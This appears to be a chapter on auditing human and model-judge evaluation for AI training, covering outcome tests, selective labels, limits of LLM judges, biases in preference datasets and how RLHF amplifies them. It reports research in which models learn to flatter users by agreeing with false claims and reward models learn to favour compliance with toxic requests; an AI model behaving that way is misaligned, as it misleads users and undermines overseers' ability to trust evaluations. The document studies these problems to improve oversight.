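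Using a model to extend a small set of expert judgements can make the standard less independent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested model judges on 54 folders of code. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated to those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model's labels. All of its judges also came from a single model family. If the labelling model belongs to that family too, the judges and the reference may well share mistakes that the 15 human-scored folders were too few to reveal.

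### The outcome test

Later outcomes can show whether evaluators held one group to a higher standard than another. If they did, the people they accepted from that group should do better later than the others they accepted. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination*.

Arbuzov gives a formula for how much better. A score is again true quality plus bias plus noise, but here the bias is +*b* for a favoured group and −*b* for a disfavoured group. Everyone whose score reaches a fixed bar gets in, so a disfavoured applicant needs an unbiased score 2*b* higher than a favoured applicant does.

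That doesn't make the disfavoured applicant 2*b* better, because high scores are partly luck. The reliability λ is the share of the variation in unbiased scores that comes from true quality:

λ = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise).

If the two groups are equally good on average, and quality and noise both follow bell curves, then among applicants exactly at the bar,

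quality gap = 2*b*λ.

To see why, suppose the bar is 70 marks, average quality is 50 in both groups, the bias is 5 marks in either direction and the reliability is 0.8. A favoured applicant who scores exactly 70 would have scored 65 without the bias. That is 15 above average, but only 80% of the excess reflects quality, so the applicant's expected quality is 50 + 0.8 × 15 = 62. A disfavoured applicant who scores 70 would have scored 75, so their expected quality is 50 + 0.8 × 25 = 70. The gap is 8 marks, or 2 × 5 × 0.8.

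Arbuzov's example measures quality as the log-odds of success. The median chance of success in the population is 5%, and the evaluators admit the top 10% of scores. The bias is 0.7, which roughly doubles the apparent odds of success for one group and halves them for the other. With a reliability of 0.8, the formula predicts a gap of 1.12 at the bar, and a simulation gave 1.121. This means a disfavoured applicant at the bar has about three times the odds of success of a favoured one.

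In the simulation, admitted members of the disfavoured group had an average chance of success of 34.1%, against 17.7% for admitted members of the favoured group, which filled 92.1% of the places. These numbers come from assumed settings, and Arbuzov has not estimated any real panel's bias. For a real case, Arbuzov cites a 2020 study of early-stage investors. Among the startups in which a male investor showed interest, those led by women later did better than those led by men.

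St George's could have tried something similar by comparing the later examination results of students who had scored just above the program's cutoff. The same method works for answers from a language model. If raters accept both confident and hesitant answers, and the hesitant answers they only just accept are correct more often than the confident ones they only just accept, the raters have probably been holding hesitant answers to a higher standard.

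### Why a gap in averages can mislead

The outcome test is easy to misapply because it concerns applicants at the bar, while many datasets contain only an average for everyone admitted. Perfectly accurate evaluators might set a bar of 70 for everybody and admit applicants who deserve 71, 72 and 73 marks from one group, and 71, 85 and 95 from another. Both groups would face the same bar, but their averages would be 72 and about 84 because the second has more outstanding applicants.

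Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality, and it can reverse a conclusion. Arbuzov cites an analysis of traffic stops in North Carolina in which the outcome test gave the opposite result from a method that estimates the bar itself.

Looking only at people near the bar removes most of this problem, but not all of it. If the groups differ in average quality, the gap at the bar becomes

2*b*λ + (1 − λ)(μ_D − μ_F),

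where μ_D is the disfavoured group's average quality and μ_F is the favoured group's. The extra term arises because an applicant's true quality tends to lie closer to the group's average than the score does. Suppose that the reliability is only 0.5, the bias is 5 marks, and the disfavoured group's average is 10 marks lower. The bias contributes a gap of +5 and the difference in averages contributes −5, so the outcomes at the bar are identical and the bias doesn't show.

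Differences in noise can also be mistaken for bias. If the evaluators are unbiased and both groups average 50, an applicant who scores 70 has an expected quality of 66 in a group whose scores have a reliability of 0.8, but only 60 in a group whose scores have a reliability of 0.5. Someone who sees this six-mark gap might conclude that the evaluators favoured the second group, when they only measured it less accurately.

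The outcome test is therefore most convincing when the evaluator has the individual scores, examines cases close to the bar, and has estimates of reliability and average quality for each group. Without these, a gap in outcomes is a reason to investigate further.

### Outcomes that are missing

A medical school can learn how its students perform in their final examinations, but not how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The people whose judgement is in question have therefore determined which outcomes can be observed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper of that title.

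The difficulty is worst when the bias is strongest. If a panel rejects every applicant from a certain group, there are no outcomes to test for that group. If it admits only a few, their results may be too few to support a conclusion.

Missing outcomes also distort tests of a model. Suppose interviewers admit applicants with weak grades only if they are impressive in person, and these students go on to do well. A model trained only on the grades and outcomes of admitted students may learn that weak grades don't matter. A test on other admitted students will support that conclusion, because the data include none of the unimpressive applicants with weak grades.

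One remedy is to admit a small random share of applicants regardless of their scores. This gives clean evidence, but it may be unacceptable if a wrong decision could hurt someone. Differences in leniency can also help if cases are assigned to evaluators at random. A lenient evaluator will admit some people whom a strict one would have rejected, and their outcomes give some idea of what the strict evaluator missed. This method provides no evidence about people whom every evaluator rejects.

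Developers of language models can avoid this problem by keeping the answers that raters reject and sending a random sample of them to an outside checker along with the accepted ones. But the problem returns when the outcome depends on a user acting on the answer, because users see only the answers that the developer's system shows them.

### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

An outcome can be recorded accurately for everyone and still be a poor reference. The standard example is an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra-care programmes. It predicted each patient's healthcare costs, on the reasoning that sicker patients cost more.

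In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with patients' actual health. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The algorithm predicted cost, and the health system had been spending less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. A correct prediction of cost therefore understated how much care they needed. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

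The algorithm's reference was cost. Many earlier decisions about who received treatment had shaped that figure, even though a sum of money looks highly independent of human judgement. The fault could therefore arise without anyone giving the algorithm a prejudiced rating. Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have exposed it, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found it by using a second outcome, illness, which was closer to the programmes' purpose.

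The same check is useful for language models. A company might treat a customer's silence as proof that its chatbot solved the problem, even though some customers go silent because they gave up or believed a wrong answer. Calling a random sample of silent customers would show how often that happens.

### How much outside data a model judge can save

Good references are expensive, so developers often try to combine a few of them with a large number of cheap verdicts from a model judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard way to do this, called prediction-powered inference:

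corrected score = judge's approval rate on the large set − judge's average excess on the reference set.

For example, a judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 200 answers with outside labels, the judge approves 78% but only 70% are good. The judge's approval rate is eight points too high, so the corrected score for the 10,000 answers is 72%. This correction removes the judge's bias on average, whatever its cause, as long as the outside labels are right. But the estimate of that bias comes from only 200 answers, and more verdicts from the judge won't make it more precise.

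Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many outside labels such methods can save. Their main theorem covers yes-or-no scores, such as whether an answer is correct. It applies when the judge's verdicts match the truth at least half of the time, but no more often than the model under test answers correctly. In that case, no unbiased method of combining the judge's verdicts with a random sample of outside labels can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers.

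The limit comes from the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. At best, the judge makes each outside label worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues showed that when the judge is no better than the model, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, which makes each label worth at most two.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. The judge passes 50 of the wrong answers and fails 50 of the right ones, so it is correct 90% of the time. But half of the answers it fails are right, and it misses half of the model's mistakes. The correlation between its verdicts and the true grades is only about 0.44, so a developer who would have needed 1,000 outside labels without the judge still needs about 800 with it. As the model improves, its mistakes become rarer, and the judge's own mistakes more easily outnumber them.

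Evaluation is less reliable without any outside labels. Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge that is right 90% of the time could, in the worst case, put two models in the wrong order even when their true scores differ by almost 20 points. Another failure can occur when a judge grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own. If several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong, the judge will rank those models in exactly the reverse order, because it marks each extra correct answer as a mistake.

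In their experiments, the savings were often much smaller than the theorem allows. They used GPT-4 and other leading models of 2024 as judges on a multiple-choice knowledge test and on conversations that experts had compared. With yes-or-no verdicts, a label was worth more than two labels used without the judge only when a leading model judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the gain stayed below a factor of two when the judge graded a stronger model. The theorem also applies to newer models, because it depends only on the judge's accuracy relative to that of the model it grades.

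The limit loosens as the judge improves. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, one expert label combined with the judge's ratings can be worth up to four expert labels alone. A judge can be this much more accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. Dorner and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to human judges. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they grade, their ratings can't replace more than half of the expert labels either.

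These savings depend on the outside labels being correct. In the example with 200 labels, suppose the experts shared one of the judge's blind spots and accepted 10 answers with wrong dates. Only 65% of the sample would really be good, and the judge's score would be 13 points too high instead of eight. The corrected score should then be 67%, but the developer would report 72%.

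## Checking the human feedback for shared errors

A developer can use some of the outside labels to check the human ratings before any model learns from them, because a reward model trained on bad labels can look almost normal. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of HH-RLHF, a public set of crowdworkers' comparisons from Anthropic. Swapping 10% lowered a reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the model, halved the average margin between its scores for preferred and rejected answers. Unlike the noise from random swaps, a blind spot can leave the accuracy score unchanged, because the test labels contain it too.

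A sensible order is to start with items whose answers the developer knows, then repeat some items, compare groups of raters, and finally search for features that predict the raters' choices but should not.

### Items with known answers

Many studies already mix in a few items with a known answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, required annotators to pass such an attention check. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and some pairs were identical. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other odd behaviour.

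These items catch raters who aren't reading, but a careful rater who mistakes confidence for accuracy will pass all of them. The known-answer items therefore also have to test for the suspected blind spot. A developer worried about confident wrong dates could write pairs in which the hesitant answer has the right date, and control pairs in which the confident answer does. If raters choose correctly in 95% of the control pairs but only 40% of the others, confidence is swaying them, because raters who didn't know the dates would do equally badly on both.

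The results need to be broken down by kind of item. If the difficult pairs make up a tenth of the test, these raters still score 89.5% overall, which looks respectable. It also matters how many raters fail. One person who fails can be retrained or replaced, but if most of them do, the developer has found a blind spot of the whole pool. (Planting errors to test an entire evaluation extends the same idea.)

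Asking raters to explain their choices is a weaker check than it seems, because a fluent justification is poor evidence of why someone chose an answer. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of answers and then justify each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Some people may have noticed a swap without reporting it, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps.

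### Repeated items

Showing a rater the same item twice reveals how much of a judgement is noise. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. To get a feel for that number, suppose a rater has a favourite in every pair and picks it with probability *p* each time. The two choices will match with probability

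*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

which is 68% when *p* is 80%. Agreement was 74% when the rater had first called one answer "much better" and 59% for "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested models only on the "much better" comparisons. That gives a cleaner test, but a developer who leaves close calls unchecked in the training data takes a risk. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, swapping the closest calls nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while swapping the clearest ones left it largely intact.

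When a rater sees the same pair of answers a second time, reversing their order helps keep a habit of picking the left-hand answer from being mistaken for consistency. The similarity study did this after a long delay, and no rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. But different raters often disagreed about whether two answers meant the same thing (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.33). Each rater seems to have had a stable idea of similarity that others did not share.

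Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings express no preference. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart out of 100. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange of greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 inconsistent cases as non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers that people give without having an opinion, and another 14 as preferences that the rater had made up on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, and may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive another.

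Rewording an item tests whether raters respond to its meaning. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

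Such swings did not average out in PluriHarms, where the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

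Stable ratings can still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and one who always reads it as "emotionally supportive" will both pass every repeat test. Interviewing a few raters about how they understood the instructions, or comparing groups of raters, can reveal the difference.

### Groups of raters and their working conditions

To find a bias that many raters share, a developer has to split them by something that might cause it, such as their country, profession or employer. A random split won't reveal it. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its data into random halves, and the preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. This showed that there were enough ratings for a stable result, but a random split puts the same mixture of people in each half, so a bias common in the pool appears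 in both.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) did this with Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons by people in several countries. For each feature of an answer, the researchers fitted one statistical model in which the feature affected everybody's choices equally and another in which the effect could differ by group, then checked whether the second fitted better by more than its extra flexibility would explain. The effect of writing in paragraphs instead of lists varied with age, education and gender. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The effect of stressing environmental sustainability varied with country and politics.

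A preference for paragraphs is a matter of taste and doesn't need correcting. But if nurses and other raters disagree about a safe dose of a medicine, the developer can use that disagreement to decide where outside labels are needed.

The same people may also judge differently under different conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress shifts many raters' choices in the same direction. They suspect that raters under strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. If a fraction *f* of comparisons come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the pool's preference moves by

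*f* × δ.

If shared conditions affect a fifth of comparisons and raise the rate of choosing one response by 15 percentage points in those comparisons, a pool that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions won't reduce this shift. Shared conditions also make raters' errors similar, so a large pool contains less information than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

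For now this is only a hypothesis. There is good evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, some of whom may also compare answers for AI developers, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no direct evidence that strain has altered anyone's comparisons. They do describe what a developer with timestamps and rater identities can look for, which is whether choices drift during a session or as the share of distressing prompts in a rater's recent work grows, and whether raters at one company shift together. The developer must first allow for changes in the prompts, models and rating instructions. If the drift then disappears, the hypothesis loses support. A controlled experiment would be more convincing, but it would need ethical review because it would deliberately distress raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's planned pilot study measures only the emotional style of models' answers,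 so it can't show whether stressed raters caused that style.

### Finding features that predict the choice

The checks described so far work best when the developer already suspects a problem. Movva and colleagues designed a three-step method to find unsuspected preferences in a set of comparisons.

**Representing the difference between the answers.** An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's describes how they differ, but in numbers that a person can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder makes the difference readable. This small neural network learns to describe each input with a few features from a fixed set, and to rebuild the input from those features. Here the set has 32 features, and on average only four are active for any pair. With so few available, the network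 does best by using each one for a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as bullet points in one answer and paragraphs in the other.

To name a feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer in each fits the description better. If its marks don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, Movva and colleagues discard the feature. About 20 of the 32 features remain in a typical dataset.

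**Regress the human choice on each feature.** The chance that the rater chose answer A is modelled as

1 / (1 + e^−(α + β*z* + γℓ)),

where *z* is the value of the feature for that pair, ℓ is the difference in the answers' word counts, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. Including ℓ matters because raters often favour longer answers, and a feature common in long answers would otherwise get the credit. A large positive β means that raters tended to choose answers with the feature. This is a correlation, so the feature need not be the reason for the choice, but a reward model can learn it either way.

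The first two steps identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences between answers on which a dataset could reveal a preference, without using the raters' choices. If both answers in every pair are equally confident, the dataset can't reveal whether raters overrate confidence, however many people rate it. The third step uses the raters' choices to find expressed preferences, the ones they actually show.

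PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the differences between answers depend on how the answers are produced. Both projects gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and they differed mostly in tone, style and willingness to engage with a topic. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in content. A developer can check the answers for important differences before paying anyone to rate them, and write new ones if any are missing.

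### What the method found in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, comments from Reddit, and votes from LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The figures below are percentage-point changes in an answer's chance of winning, after controlling for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
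|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

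Raters in different datasets sometimes had opposite preferences. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests, while LMArena users voted against refusals. Developers often combine such datasets, so they could be training a model on contradictory preferences.

A feature's name can also be misleading. When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that the losing answers had brought up sustainability where nobody had asked about it, such as in advice on what to wear to a formal event. The raters' choices were reasonable and need not reflect hostility to environmentalism, since 75% of Community Alignment's raters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could learn from these choices to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in answers to questions about it.

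In examples of LMArena's votes against refusals, the losing answer had often declined a toxic request and the winning one had fulfilled it. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the original votes. It scored 8.9% on a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would score 25%. They then reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and its accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics, did not change significantly. A small, identifiable part of the data had therefore caused much of the model's poor safety accuracy. The test did not measure how safe a chatbot trained with that reward model would be.

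LMArena's votes also determine a public ranking of models. After the same 1,000 reversals, the ratings of 16 of the 30 models that Movva and colleagues examined changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. A developer who trained on the original votes and measured progress by the ranking could have seen a less safe model score higher in both training and the ranking.

### Sycophancy in preference data

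Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested features that they listed in advance. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they asked GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A regression on those features predicted 71.3% of the human choices in held-out data, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same dataset. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also preferred truthful answers when everything else was equal.

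The analysis became a standard explanation of why models flatter their users. But it counted agreement with users who were right together with agreement with users who were wrong, and only the second is a mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. A model grader judged whether the user's claim was valid, then placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The first three rows below show how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points. The last row shows the same difference for inappropriate agreement only. Chatbot Arena is the older name of LMArena.

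| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Inappropriate agreement only | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

Much of the apparent preference for flattery was a preference for agreeing with people who were right. A large exception is that Chatbot Arena's users clearly favoured answers that went along with their invalid claims about morals or relationships. Even Community Alignment, which looks nearly neutral overall, has a gap of +10.1 points for invalid factual claims among American raters, although that figure comes from only 375 pairs. A dataset's overall average can therefore hide the cases that matter most.

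These results depend on the grader judging correctly which claims are valid. It matched the majority verdict of three of the paper's authors on 92% of 299 examples, and two other model graders found gaps in the same direction. But if the grader and the raters both mistake a false claim for a true one, the grader will count the raters' agreement with it as appropriate.

### Biases that nobody recognises

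Any search for features has this weakness, because someone has to name the feature and recognise it as wrong. If doctors rating medical answers all prefer an outdated treatment, Movva and colleagues' method might show that answers recommending it win more often, but an analyst with the same training as the doctors would see nothing wrong.

The method is also poorly suited to finding factual mistakes. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Such an audit could show that raters like definitive answers, as they do on Reddit, but not that they like definitive answers with wrong dates. The named features also leave much of the raters' choices unexplained. On average, they achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

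People can disagree about whether a feature is wrong. One of the LMArena votes against refusals was for a macabre comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers, which the other model had refused to write. Many people would side with the voter, so reversing that vote would impose a content policy rather than correct a mistake. A developer who relabels data should write down the standard used and keep the original votes.

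A gentler remedy is to give suspect comparisons less weight. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a factor β to the usual reward-model formula, so that the predicted chance of preferring A to B becomes

1 / (1 + e^−β(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

When β is close to zero, the choice has almost no influence on the scores. Horter and colleagues set β separately for each comparison. A model judge estimates the probability *D* that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

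β = 1 / (1 + e^−*k*(θ − *D*)),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and *k* controls how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and *k* is 10, a choice with a *D* of 0.9 gets a β of about 0.02, and one with a *D* of 0.1 gets about 0.98. Because *D* depends on the answer chosen, a rater who avoids the trap in a tricky question keeps nearly full influence.

To test this, Horter and colleagues used a large set of questions designed to trigger known biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. They labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Before this training, a language model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. After ordinary training on these labels, it did so less than 2% of the time. When trained with the adjusted weights instead, it did so 67.6% of the time.

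The labels were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well a judge can spot biased choices by real raters. The method also needed outside answers for 20 examples of each bias, which Horter and colleagues used to find the biases that the judge tended to get backwards and reverse its scores for them. The benefit depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the weighting improved results by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four that it identified with less than 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing, the gain was at most one point.

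## Predicting which errors training will enlarge

Training can shrink, copy or enlarge the errors that survive the checks on the ratings. It averages away some, such as a rater's occasional misclick, and copies others, such as a false date that most raters believe. It can enlarge errors when it rewards a model for high scores, because the model can learn to produce answers that the evaluator scores too highly, including kinds of answer that no rater compared. Outside labels are scarce, so a developer should use them on the errors that training is likely to copy or enlarge.

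### How a small lean becomes a rule

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair are equally good and differ only in that one is confident and the other hesitant. The raters pick the confident answer 53 times, slightly more than the 50 expected by chance.

A model that predicts these choices is most accurate if it always picks the confident answer, which makes it right 53% of the time. If it picked the confident answer in a random 53% of pairs, as the raters did, it would be right only 50.2% of the time (0.53² + 0.47²). Training for accuracy therefore turns a 53% preference into a 100% preference by removing the noise in the raters' choices. This preference decides more cases when the raters' choices depend less on quality.

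The lean grows only when the model has to commit to one answer. A model that reports a 53% probability has copied the lean at its original size. (An experiment in which people judged faces, described in a later section, found this kind of growth in a trained model.)

The same arithmetic can correct mistakes. *Transcendence* (2024) considers an expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks one at random. Suppose the expert picks at random from ten possible answers 40% of the time. A model that copies the expert will be right 64% of the time and give each of the nine wrong answers 4% of the time. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how often it gives less likely answers, makes it more accurate. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so the model is right 97% of the time.

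*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that this works with several experts as long as their errors are uncorrelated. If 64% of the experts' answers had contained the same mistake, the lower temperature would have made the model repeat it 97% of the time.

### Models that outperform their labellers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model trained on a weak model's labels would simply copy its mistakes. They trained a small model from the GPT-4 family on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels for comparison. Their measure of success was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

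(student's accuracy − labeller's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − labeller's accuracy).

If the labeller scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, the students almost always beat their labellers, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. For the smallest labeller and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

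The students recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred, usually about 10% and almost never more than 20%. The "correct" labels for this task were also human preferences, so even a student that recovered the whole gap would only have predicted the raters' preferences better, including the errors they shared. The experiment therefore can't show that a reward model avoids a human blind spot.

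To see which errors disappear, Burns and colleagues made artificial labels for a set of science questions and trained a student on them, a simple classifier that used all of a language model's internal features. In one version, the labeller was the same kind of classifier restricted to some of those features. The student could therefore reproduce the labeller's mistakes exactly, and it hardly improved on the labeller. In another version, the labels were just as accurate but the mistakes were random, and the student was much more accurate than its labels. Finally, the researchers added random mistakes to the labels from a labeller that used 300 features. The student came close to that labeller's original accuracy, so it had removed the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones.

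Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a formula for this, assuming a simple (linear) student and measuring error as average squared error. In their main case, the labellers' error splits into a part *T* that the student can represent and a part *F* that it can't:

- labellers' error = *T* + *F*
- student's error = *T* + *A*

*A* is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student beats its labellers only if *F* is larger than *A*. In one example, the labellers have an average squared error of 5, and the student's error is 6 if it can represent the larger part of their mistakes and 3 if it can't. Fine-tuning a language model isn't linear, so the formula is only a guide.

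A language model can easily represent many of the relevant blind spots. For example, it can tell whether an answer is long, confident or agreeable, so it can learn a rater's tendency to overrate such answers. Misclicks follow no such pattern. If a regression on a few readable features predicts the raters' mistakes, a reward model can probably learn them too.

Human errors may be easier for a model to copy than the errors in Burns and colleagues' main experiments, where the labeller was a small model. Larger students copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones did, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard for a larger one to imitate. But language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be good at imitating human errors.

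Longer training can also make the student copy more of the labeller's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the labeller, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it learned those mistakes, even before it had seen all the training examples once. Stopping when accuracy against correct labels peaked raised the recovered share by about 5 percentage points for preference prediction and 15 for the language tasks. A developer can use some outside labels to decide when to stop, but needs a separate set for the final test.

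Later work has not removed the problem. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes a way to select trustworthy labels, reports that performance still falls short of training on correct labels. It also cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise training when the new data differ from the old.

### What RLHF aims for

In RLHF, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores usually come from the reward-model formula given earlier, known as the Bradley–Terry model. It can also be written in terms of odds:

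log(chance that people prefer A / chance that they prefer B) = *r*(A) − *r*(B).

A preference of 55 to 45 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. The model also assumes that the odds multiply, so if people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1. When real choices don't follow this pattern, no set of scores fits them all.

RLHF then looks for a model that earns a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. It maximises

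average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability. In this formula β is the strength of optimisation, although many papers use the same letter for the weight on the distance, so that a larger β means weaker optimisation. The best model by this standard gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability

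π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) × e^(β*r*(*x*,*y*)) / *Z*(*x*),

where π₀ is the starting model's probability and *Z* is the average of e^(β*r*) over the starting model's answers. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. In effect, training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that rises exponentially with its reward.

### When a behaviour grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to work out when training increases a behaviour. In one of its test prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. If answers that agree with this false belief earn 0.2 more reward than corrections, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β), which is about 2.7 when the strength β is 5. If half of the starting model's answers agree, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2.7:1, so 73% of answers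 agree after training. The table also shows what happens when agreement starts out rarer.

| Answers that agree before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 5 | After, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% | 45% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 6.9% |

Raters who prefer agreement with the user by only 55 to 45 can produce a model that agrees 88% of the time. But the effect is small if the starting model almost always corrects the user.

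The general result allows rewards to vary within each group of answers. Let *g* be 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't. Then

new share − old share = Cov(*g*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*.

The covariance is calculated over the starting model's answers to a prompt. It is positive when answers that show the behaviour have a higher average weight than the others. In the example with β = 5, the weights are 2.72 for agreement and 1 for correction. Dividing the covariance of 0.43 by *Z*, which is 1.86, gives the increase of 23 percentage points.

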